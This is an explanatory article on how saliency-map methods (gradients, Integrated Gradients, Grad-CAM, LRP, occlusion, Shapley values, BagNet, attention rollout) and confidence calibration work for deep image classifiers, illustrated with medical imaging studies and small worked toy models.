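# Saliency maps and probabilistic uncertainty in deep image classifiers

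## Image classifiers, their explanations and their confidence

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one or more categories. One classifier sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant, while another detects pneumonia, an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which perform many layers of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Even someone who has a copy of the network and can inspect all of its arithmetic cannot tell from the weights why it classified a particular X-ray as "pneumonia".

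Researchers have developed two kinds of aid for people who use such answers. A saliency map, or heatmap, is a picture showing a score for how much each pixel or region of the image influences the classifier's output. Each score is called an attribution. An uncertainty estimate is a number that indicates how likely the output is to be wrong.

### From pixels to probabilities

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In an ordinary greyscale image, each number gives the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. The convolutional neural network (CNN), which came to dominate computer vision after its success in a 2012 object recognition competition, processes this grid layer by layer. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps for radiologists.

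The basic tool is the kernel, a small grid of weights, typically three by three. The program lays the kernel over one corner of the image, multiplies each of the nine weights by the pixel underneath, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid, called a feature map. Then it shifts the kernel by a pixel and repeats this until it has covered the image. Suppose the kernel has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Over an even grey area the products cancel and the sum is 0. Where the left column covers three black pixels, with brightness 0, and the right column covers three pixels of brightness 200, the sum is 600. The feature map therefore has large values wherever the image changes from dark to light, going left to right. Other kernels respond to other patterns, and a layer has many kernels, each with its own feature map.

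The network then usually replaces every negative number in the feature maps with zero, a step known as ReLU. Without this step, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single weighted sum. The network usually also shrinks the maps by pooling, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each two-by-two block. The next layer's kernels pass over these smaller maps instead of the original pixels, so each of their sums draws on a wider area of the image. Over successive layers, edges combine into outlines and textures, which combine into more complex shapes.

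Finally, the network turns its feature maps into an answer. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a CNN called DenseNet-121 on X-rays of 320 by 320 pixels. Its last convolutional layers produce 1,024 feature maps of only 10 by 10 numbers. The network averages each map to a single number. For each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung, it then multiplies the 1,024 averages by a different set of weights and adds up the results to get a raw score.

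A raw score of this kind is a logit. It can be any number, positive or negative, and has no direct reading as a probability. Where the categories exclude one another, the softmax function converts logits into probabilities. If the logit of category *i* is *z*ᵢ, then

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the categories. With a logit of 2 for "disease" and 0 for "healthy", the exponentials are about 7.39 and 1, and the probability of disease is 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. Only the gap between the logits matters, so logits of 12 and 10 would give the same 88%. An X-ray, however, can show an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs at once. For such cases the network applies a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), to each logit separately, which is the same as a softmax against a single rival whose logit is fixed at 0. The 14 probabilities of the chest X-ray network come from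 sigmoids and need not add up to 100%.

Nobody chooses the kernels by hand. During training the program runs labelled images through the network, and a loss function measures how far the output lies from the correct label. Every weight *w* then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss *L*:

*w* ← *w* − α · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where α sets the size of the step. After many thousands of such steps the outputs come to match the labels. The procedure rewards correct labels and nothing else, so any pattern that separates the categories in the training images will serve, whether or not a doctor would accept it as a reason.

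The vision transformer described by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers with a code for its position, and feeds the lists to a type of network originally designed for words in a sentence. In each layer, self-attention updates every patch with a weighted mixture of all the others, while a CNN kernel combines only neighbours. An extra list, the class token, gathers information from the patches, and a final layer computes the logits from it. A transformer needs more training images than a CNN because it has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it scored a few percentage points below comparable CNNs when trained on mid-sized collections, but matched or beat them after training on 14 million to 300 million images. Medical collections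 are usually much smaller. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that transformers lead in many domains but that CNNs often do better when data are scarce, and *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) reports that carefully redesigned CNNs can match transformers. Both types are in use, and the calculations that follow the logits are the same for both.

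### Where the evidence lies and whether the answer is right

Suppose a network gives an X-ray an 88% probability of pneumonia. A doctor may want to know which parts of the image produced that figure and how likely the answer is to be wrong. A heatmap addresses the first question. For the second, she can start from the 88% itself or from a more elaborate estimate made by running several networks and comparing their outputs.

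*Visualizing Uncertainty and Saliency Maps of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Seo, 2019) was an early proposal to show doctors both saliency maps and uncertainty estimates for the same medical image model. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) treats explanations and uncertainty estimates as complementary, each making a different aspect of a model transparent. A heatmap can't be relied on to reveal a wrong answer by highlighting the wrong part of the image, though people who agree that the two are complementary may still expect it to.

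Chapagai and colleagues ran their networks on chest X-rays from the training hospital and from hospitals in Stanford and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the site. For each flag, the researchers measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of attribution inside the chest region by the share of the image that the region covers. A heatmap with attribution spread evenly over the image scores 1. For DenseNet-121, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct flags and false alarms, and fewer than 3% of flags scored below 1.

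A network may wrongly report a tumour with high probability because a pattern in the lung resembles one. An explanation that shows a doctor where the evidence lies will correctly locate it in the lung, but it won't show whether the tumour exists. *Explainability and uncertainty* (Salvi, Seoni and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a model can consistently find the relevant features and still misinterpret them.

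She can't detect the mistake from the high probability either. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) calls a wrong prediction with a high confidence score a silent failure. It points out that even a perfectly calibrated classifier, one whose stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, can produce many of them. If such a classifier gives 1,000 images a confidence of 90%, about 100 of the answers are wrong, and they have the same 90% confidence as the correct ones.

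A heatmap can also mark signs of a disease that the network misses. *Ensembles of Convolutional Neural Networks models for pediatric pneumonia diagnosis* (2020) shows a child's X-ray with a consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid instead of air. The heatmap for "consolidation" marked it in the upper left lung, but the network gave consolidation a probability of only 26.3% and classified the image as clear. The heatmap showed where the evidence for the disease was, but not whether there was enough of it for the network to report the disease.

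Confidence scores also may not reveal when a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature. Salvi and colleagues cite a classifier that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant when a ruler lay beside it, because the training photographs of malignant lesions contained more rulers. In a clinic where rulers also appeared more often beside malignant lesions, such a network could be right most of the time, and its confidence could match its accuracy. A heatmap that highlighted the ruler would immediately expose the problem. This is probably the best argument for heatmaps, but it holds only if the heatmap marks what the network actually used.

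### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model used, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects the model to use. The distinction comes from work on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) sets it out and warns that confusing the two is dangerous.

For the network that responds to rulers, a heatmap that peaks on the lesion is plausible but unfaithful. It is worse than a faithful but implausible heatmap that peaks on the ruler, because it would persuade a dermatologist that the network works the way she does. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that a plausible explanation convinces people regardless of whether the model is correct or the explanation is faithful.

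Plausibility is the easier property to measure, because a person can supply the standard. Chapagai and colleagues checked whether the brightest point of a heatmap fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for a finding. For DenseNet-121, it did in 57.5% of cases on a benchmark set, compared with 88.8% for the points that other radiologists marked. However, the hit rate cannot show why a point missed. Either the heatmap may misrepresent what the network used, or the network may really have used something outside the outline.

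Faithfulness has no such standard, because nobody has an independent record of what a deep network used. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness until someone has solved this problem, and argues that implausible explanations are the really useful ones. The advice is strict, since a heatmap can fail a test of faithfulness even if no test can prove it faithful. But the remark about implausible explanations fits the ruler case well, because a doctor learns little about the network from a heatmap that only ever confirms what she expected.

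### Trust and reliance

A heatmap or a confidence score also affects the person who sees it, and people often confuse trust with reliance when describing this effect. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) adopts the engineering psychologists Lee and See's definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how often a person follows the model's advice. Researchers use questionnaires to measure trust and observe people's decisions to measure reliance.

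People are more likely to rely on a system they trust, but workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also matter. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but turned to AI more often. One complaint was that AI is "terrible at math", but students had nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

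A doctor using a classifier needs appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. More reliance is therefore not in itself an improvement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. If a classifier is right on 90 of 100 X-rays, a doctor who accepts all 100 answers over-relies ten times. A colleague who rejects the ten errors along with 30 correct answers never over-relies, but under-relies 30 times. Showing a plausible heatmap beside every answer could easily lead the colleague towards accepting all 100, which would raise reliance without making either doctor better at spotting the errors.

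### A toy model with three patches

Real networks are too large to follow by hand, so a very small one will help. An image has just three patches, A, B and C, each of intensity 1. A model computes its logit for "disease" by multiplying each patch's intensity by a weight and adding the results:

*z* = *w*_A · *x*_A + *w*_B · *x*_B + *w*_C · *x*_C.

These three models form an ensemble, a group of networks that have the same task and the same kind of training but different weights, for example because training started from different random numbers. Each probability in the table is the sigmoid of a logit.

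| Ensemble member | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Logit | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

All three members rely equally on A. B counts as evidence for disease in member 1, counts against it in member 2 and has no effect in member 3. None uses C. The logits average 2 and the probabilities average about 85%.

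In this example, unlike in a real network, we know the faithful explanation. With every intensity at 1, each patch contributes its weight, so a faithful heatmap of member 1 gives A a score of 2, B a score of 1 and C a score of 0. If a doctor expected to find the disease in C, that heatmap would be implausible but still faithful. If A is the right organ but the patient is healthy, all three members are wrong, even though their average confidence is still 85% and A is still the brightest patch.

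Averaging the three members' heatmaps hides how they differ on B. B's contributions of +1, −1 and 0 average to zero, the same as C's, even though C contributes nothing in any member. This toy example leaves out the non-linear steps of a real network, where a patch's influence depends on the rest of the image, but the same cancellation can happen there.

Researchers have combined explanation and uncertainty in four main ways. First, they calibrate the classifier before explaining it, because a heatmap made by hiding parts of the image and measuring the change in probability depends on how the model's scores become probabilities. Second, they measure explanation spread, which is how much the heatmap for one image varies across ensemble members. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method that computes a map of average saliency and a map of its variance. In the toy example, B has a spread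 and A has none. Third, they trace the uncertainty itself back to regions of the image, which in the toy example means assigning the whole difference between logits of 1 and 3 to B. Fourth, they use heatmaps to catch errors, in the hope that the heatmap of a wrong answer will differ measurably from that of a right one.

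## How saliency maps are computed

A saliency method takes a trained network, an image and a category such as "pneumonia", and produces an attribution for every pixel or region. It usually explains the category's logit instead of its softmax probability, because the probability can also rise when the logits of other categories fall. Some methods measure how the logit responds to a tiny change in a pixel, some measure how far it drops when a whole region is removed, and some divide the logit among the pixels or regions. Nearly all of them give the same heatmap for the linear toy models above, but they often give different heatmaps for a real network.

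### Gradients

Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight affects the loss during training, can also work out how each pixel affects a logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to score pixel *i* by

*s*ᵢ = |∂*z*/∂*x*ᵢ|.

Each pixel in a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, and the method keeps the largest of the three gradient magnitudes. The justification given for using the gradient is that, close to a given image, the network behaves approximately like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

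For the first member of the toy ensemble, the gradient is (2, 1, 0) whatever the image, even if patch A is black and contributes nothing. Gradient times input takes the brightness into account:

*a*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · ∂*z*/∂*x*ᵢ.

With all three intensities at 1, the attributions are 1 × 2, 1 × 1 and 1 × 0, or (2, 1, 0), and they add up to the logit of 3. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. But Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, a heatmap computed this way will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

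Gradient maps also look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image by an amount too small to see and found that the derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply, although the network classified every version correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of *n* noisy copies of the image:

*M*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *s*(*x* + noise).

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. They saw little further change beyond 50 noisy copies, which take 50 times as much computation as a single map. In 200 images they inspected, the result looked more coherent than the plain gradient. That is a judgement of plausibility, and they acknowledge that the speckle in the plain gradient could be a true description of the network. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, add that averaging the signed gradients gives the exact gradient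 of a smoothed version of the model, but averaging their absolute values does not give the gradient of any smoothed model.

A more serious failure is saturation, where the network's response to a feature has levelled off. Suppose a network computes

*z* = 2 · min(1, 2*x*_A) + *x*_B.

With every intensity at 1, the logit is 3, the same as for the first toy member. But A's contribution reached its maximum of 2 at half brightness, so a tiny change in A has no effect, and gradient times input gives (0, 1, 0). Hiding A by setting it to 0, however, lowers the logit from 3 to 1, whereas hiding B only lowers it to 2. Hiding patches therefore ranks A as the most important patch, even though gradient times input gives it a score of 0. Real networks can easily cap a contribution in this way, since min(1, *u*) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − *u*).

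Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The method starts from a baseline image *x*′, usually black, moves in a straight line to the real image and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*z*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

In the example, the gradient for A is 4 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second. The average is 2, so the attributions are (2, 1, 0). They add up to the difference between the logits of the image and the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, each requiring a forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking the total and adding steps if it is off.

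The result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the black ball disappears from the map again. This could matter for a collapsed lung, which can leave a dark pocket of air on an X-ray. Using a blurred image or random noise as the baseline avoids that problem but gives a different map.

Integrated Gradients attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) give the example of a function that equals *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ while both inputs are at most 1, and 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ once both are above 1. At the points (4, 4) and (1.5, 1.5), the function is therefore three times as sensitive to *x*₁ as to *x*₂. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes 10 to *x*₁ and 6 to *x*₂ at (4, 4), but 2.5 to *x*₁ and 3.5 to *x*₂ at (1.5,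 1.5). Similarly, the explanation of a bright image includes the network's behaviour on dim images that did not come from any patient. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line was the natural choice because it is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they propose other sets of conditions that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. Researchers are still trying other paths, for example in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025).

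Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes the backward pass. At each ReLU, ordinary backpropagation blocks the returning signal if the unit's input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks it if the signal itself is negative, so only influences that raise the score get through. The maps are sharp and take no more computation than a plain gradient, but the modified signal is no longer the gradient of the network. The maps also barely distinguish between categories. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues showed 43 online workers heatmaps for one of the two kinds of object in each photograph. The workers named the right object in only 44% of cases with guided backpropagation, and in 61% when the researchers multiplied the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, which is described next.

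### Class activation maps

The chest X-ray network described earlier averages its final feature maps before it weights and adds them. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that the order of these steps makes no difference. If we weight and add the feature maps *A*ₖ first, we get a class activation map, or CAM:

*M*(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

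The average of *M* over all positions is the logit, apart from any constant that the last layer adds. CAM therefore splits the logit exactly among the cells of the final feature maps. It only works for networks with this layout, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers of other networks and retrain them, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

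Grad-CAM removes that restriction by taking the weights from gradients. For a layer with *Z* positions, Selvaraju and colleagues calculate a weight for each feature map, or channel,

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*),

and then the map

*L* = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · *A*ₖ).

The ReLU discards cells that count against the category. In a network with the CAM layout, αₖ equals *w*ₖ up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass that stops at the last convolutional layer.

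Stopping at the last convolutional layer also makes the method's maps coarse. This layer responds to whole parts of objects, which helps to separate one category from another, but pooling has shrunk its feature maps. In the X-ray network, each cell covers a square of the image 32 pixels wide. Software enlarges and smooths the grid by interpolation, which produces the soft blobs in the finished heatmap. A small nodule and a rib inside the same cell share one score. That score also depends on pixels outside the square, because earlier kernels have mixed neighbouring areas.

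Averaging the gradient also discards information. Suppose a feature map has the value 1 in two cells, and the gradient is +1 in the left cell and −1 in the right. The average is 0, so the feature map contributes nothing to the Grad-CAM heatmap, although one cell raised the logit and the other lowered it. HiResCAM, one of many variants that Sarpong and Commey catalogue, multiplies the gradient and feature map cell by cell, so it would keep both cells' contributions. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It masks the image with each feature map and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight. For the X-ray network, this would require 1,024 forward passes per heatmap.

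A coarse map can still be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses without changing the total number of images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

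### Dividing the score layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the logit as a quantity to share out. It starts with the whole logit at the output and moves backwards. Each unit *j* divides its relevance *R*ⱼ among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *x*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ) · *R*ⱼ.

In the first toy member, A contributed 2 of the 3 units and B contributed 1, so their relevances are 2 and 1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the method takes about as much computation as one gradient.

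The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 2 and −1.99, the denominator is 0.01 and the shares are 200 and −199 times the unit's relevance. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this, and the γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers, so "LRP" can refer to several calculations. Sarpong and Commey report that the ε-rule reduces to gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases (the constants that most layers add to their weighted sums). In such a network, LRP with the ε-rule therefore has the same saturation problem as gradient times input.

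The dependence on internal details is a disadvantage. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks with identical outputs for every input and found that LRP gave them different attributions, as did DeepLIFT, a related method that passes back differences from a reference image. A doctor could not tell these networks apart by their answers, yet she would see two different heatmaps.

Srinivas and Fleuret deal with biases by giving them a share of their own. For a ReLU network they prove that

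*z* = Σᵢ *x*ᵢ · ∂*z*/∂*x*ᵢ + Σₘ *b*ₘ · ∂*z*/∂*b*ₘ,

where *b*ₘ runs over all the biases. In the saturated example, this attributes 1 to patch B and 2 to a constant inside the network, which adds up to 3 but leaves A with nothing. In a convolutional network, each bias acts at every position of a feature map, so its share has a location too. FullGrad turns these shares into layers of a picture and adds them to gradient times input. To make them visible, however, it takes absolute values, rescales each layer to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it, after which the numbers no longer add up to the logit. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also notes that the usual implementation omits the biases of fully connected layers. When Sarpong and Commey list FullGrad as complete, this is true of the equation but not of the heatmap.

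### Hiding parts of the image

Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of a network. The simplest, occlusion, slides a square over the image and records the drop in the logit at each position:

*a*(patch) = *z*(image) − *z*(image with the patch hidden).

Moving the square through 400 positions takes 400 forward passes, plus one for the intact image. The user must also choose a fill-in, the content that replaces the hidden region, such as black or a blur. An unnatural fill-in can change the classifier's output, so the drop may have little to do with the missing evidence.

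Occlusion has a blind spot for redundant evidence. Suppose either of two patches is enough for the diagnosis:

*z* = 2 · min(1, *x*_A + *x*_B).

When patches A and B both have the value 1, the logit is 2. Hiding either patch alone leaves the logit at 2, so occlusion gives each patch a score of 0, even though hiding both would reduce the logit to 0. Pneumonia in both lungs could produce this result.

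RISE hides many regions at once. It generates *N* random masks, in which each pixel stays visible with probability *p*, and calculates

*a*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σₙ *z*(image under mask *n*) · *m*ₙᵢ / *p*,

where *m*ₙᵢ is 1 if pixel *i* is visible in mask *n* and 0 if it is hidden. This estimates the average score of the images in which the pixel is visible. For the first toy member with *p* = ½, the exact answer is (2.5, 2, 1.5). The ranking is correct, but C scores 1.5 even though the model doesn't use it, so only differences between RISE scores mean anything.

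LIME also tests masked images but fits a simple linear model *g* to the results. It chooses the *g* that minimises

Σ π(*m*) · (*z*(image under mask *m*) − *g*(*m*))² + Ω(*g*),

where π gives more weight to masks that hide little and Ω penalises complicated models. The coefficients of *g* are the attributions, usually one for each of a few dozen segments of the image. They depend on the segments, the fill-in and the choice of π. If the sampled images stay within a flat stretch of the network's response, LIME can miss a saturated feature just as the gradient does.

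Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. Imagine revealing the patches one at a time. Each patch gets the change in the logit at the moment it appears, averaged over every possible order:

*a*ᵢ = average over orders of [*z*(earlier patches and *i*) − *z*(earlier patches)].

In the redundant example, A adds 2 if it comes before B and 0 if it comes after, so it gets 1, and so does B.

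| Method | 2*x*_A + *x*_B | 2 · min(1, 2*x*_A) + *x*_B | 2 · min(1, *x*_A + *x*_B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Occlusion with black | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Shapley values, black fill-in | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree here, but they can differ. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to *x*₁, the smaller input, whereas Shapley values attribute half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, admit that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

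Exact Shapley values require a forward pass for every combination of visible and hidden features. Thirty segments have more than a billion combinations, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features if each pixel is a feature. KernelSHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations, using a regression like LIME's with specially chosen weights. Many of the combinations produce images unlike any in the training data, which is also a problem with occlusion.

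Gradient-based and perturbation maps disagree on real photographs as well. Selvaraju and colleagues compared heatmaps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both ranked all regions in the same order, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They used occlusion as the standard of faithfulness, so they took the higher correlation as evidence that Grad-CAM was more faithful. But both correlations are low, and because occlusion can miss redundant evidence, we can't tell from them which of the maps was wrong.

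### A network that computes its own evidence map

All of these methods explain an already trained network. The alternative is to make the heatmap part of the network's calculation. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, using a sparse BagNet that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes.

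The network in effect cuts a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels into overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels, one every 8 pixels. It scores each patch without any information from the rest of the image, and the scores form an evidence map *A* for each class. The average of each map is the logit for its class. During training, the network minimises

*L* = cross-entropy + λ Σ |*A*ᵢⱼ|,

where cross-entropy measures the error of the predicted probabilities. The other term, an L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of all the patch scores. It pushes scores towards zero unless they improve the classification enough to pay for themselves, so most of the map stays empty. A larger λ gives a sparser map but can reduce accuracy.

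The BagNet's map accounts for the whole logit, with no baseline or fill-in to choose. Each patch's score depends only on the 33 by 33 pixels in that patch. CAM also splits its logit exactly, but each of its cells may depend on a much larger part of the image.

Within each patch, the BagNet is an ordinary deep network, so the map can't show whether a high score came from a tiny haemorrhage, the blood vessel beside it or a speck of dust on the lens. Because the patches overlap, most pixels belong to about 17 of them, so the map doesn't assign the evidence to individual pixels. A doctor still has to guess what mattered in the patch, though she has far less to look at than the whole image.

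To check the locations, three ophthalmologists marked lesions on 65 test images. Djoumessi and colleagues drew up to 12 boxes around the highest-scoring patches in each image and calculated the proportion of boxes that contained a marked lesion. It was 0.941 for the sparse BagNet (the article's text also gives 0.960) and 0.656 for guided backpropagation on a ResNet-50, a standard CNN. On five external datasets, the proportion ranged from 0.656 to 0.965 for the BagNet and never exceeded 0.336 for guided backpropagation.

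The gap is large, but it measures plausibility, as the hit rate on chest X-rays does. The two kinds of map also came from different networks, which may account for part of the gap. The proportion does not count lesions that no box covered.

Restricting the BagNet to small patches slightly reduces performance. It was 90.6% accurate on the internal test images, against 91.4% for the ResNet-50, and 82.5% against 88.7% on one outside collection, though it did better than the ResNet-50 on some others. The design suits early retinopathy because the lesions are tiny, but Djoumessi and colleagues warn that the explanations may be poor when lesions cover much of the retina. It would suit detecting an enlarged heart even less, since no small patch shows how wide the heart is compared with the chest.

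### Vision transformers and current practice

Gradient and perturbation methods run on a vision transformer without modification, because they only need its inputs, outputs and derivatives. CAM has no convolutional feature maps to work with. Many researchers use the attention weights instead, which record how strongly each patch draws on every other patch. Attention rollout multiplies these weights through all the layers:

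*R* = Π (*A*ₗ + *I*)/2.

Here *A*ₗ is the table of attention weights in layer *l*, and the identity matrix *I* stands for the part of each patch's information that the layer passes on unchanged. The network computes its answer from the class token, and that token's row of *R* gives the heatmap.

Rollout produces the same map for every category, so it can't separate the evidence for pneumonia from the evidence for an enlarged heart. It also leaves out the steps between the attention layers. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which quite different attention weights led to nearly identical predictions. Gradient-weighted rollout multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the chosen logit, which makes the map specific to a category. Another method extends LRP through the attention layers and the steps between them. *LibraGrad* (2024) instead adjusts how gradients flow back through a transformer,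 to improve gradient-based attributions in general.

Most methods used in 2025 and 2026 date from the 2010s or are descended from methods of that decade. Djoumessi and colleagues compared their BagNet with guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients because both had done well in an earlier clinical evaluation. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, applied plain and gradient-weighted rollout to transformers that identify 200 species of birds. They considered the plain version acceptable because each photograph had only one labelled bird. Their heatmaps have 14 by 14 cells, as many as Grad-CAM's on some older CNNs, because the transformer first cuts the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches.

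Because attributions depend so much on the settings, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that publish them. A heatmap labeled only "Integrated Gradients" is incomplete by their standard, because a reader can't interpret it without knowing the baseline.

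## How image classifiers estimate their own uncertainty

An image classifier already computes a softmax or sigmoid probability for its answer, so using that probability to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong takes no extra computation. But neither formula ensures that answers given a probability of 88% are right 88% of the time.

Training can encourage overconfidence. The usual loss for a labelled image, cross-entropy, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct category. Suppose the correct category has a logit of 2 and the only other category has a logit of 0. Then *p* is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits leaves the predicted category unchanged but raises *p* to 0.98 and lowers the loss to 0.018. A network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss by enlarging its logits.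 This also makes it more confident on new images, including those it gets wrong.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) studied a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy got worse. Its average confidence was well above its accuracy, whereas the two were close in an older five-layer network. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew with depth and width, though Guo and colleagues did not claim that these caused it.

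Softmax also assigns no probability to the possibility that an image fits none of the categories. A skin lesion classifier given a photograph of a carpet still divides 100% of the probability between benign and malignant.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

A classifier is calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*,

P(answer is correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

With a limited number of test images, researchers can only check this approximately. They sort the images into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 1,000 images:

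| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 97% | 89% | 8 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*n*) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

In the example, the ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 8, or 8 percentage points. The result depends on the choice of bins, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a classifier that gives every X-ray a 10% probability of pneumonia is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish patients who have pneumonia from those who don't.

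Temperature scaling is the standard repair. It divides every logit by the same positive number *T* before the softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

The developer picks the temperature *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images held back from training. Dividing logits of 2 and 0 by *T* = 2 gives 1 and 0, which lowers the top category's probability from 88% to 73%. The top category stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) mentions a variant with a separate temperature for each class, but Guo and colleagues found a single temperature surprisingly effective on most datasets.

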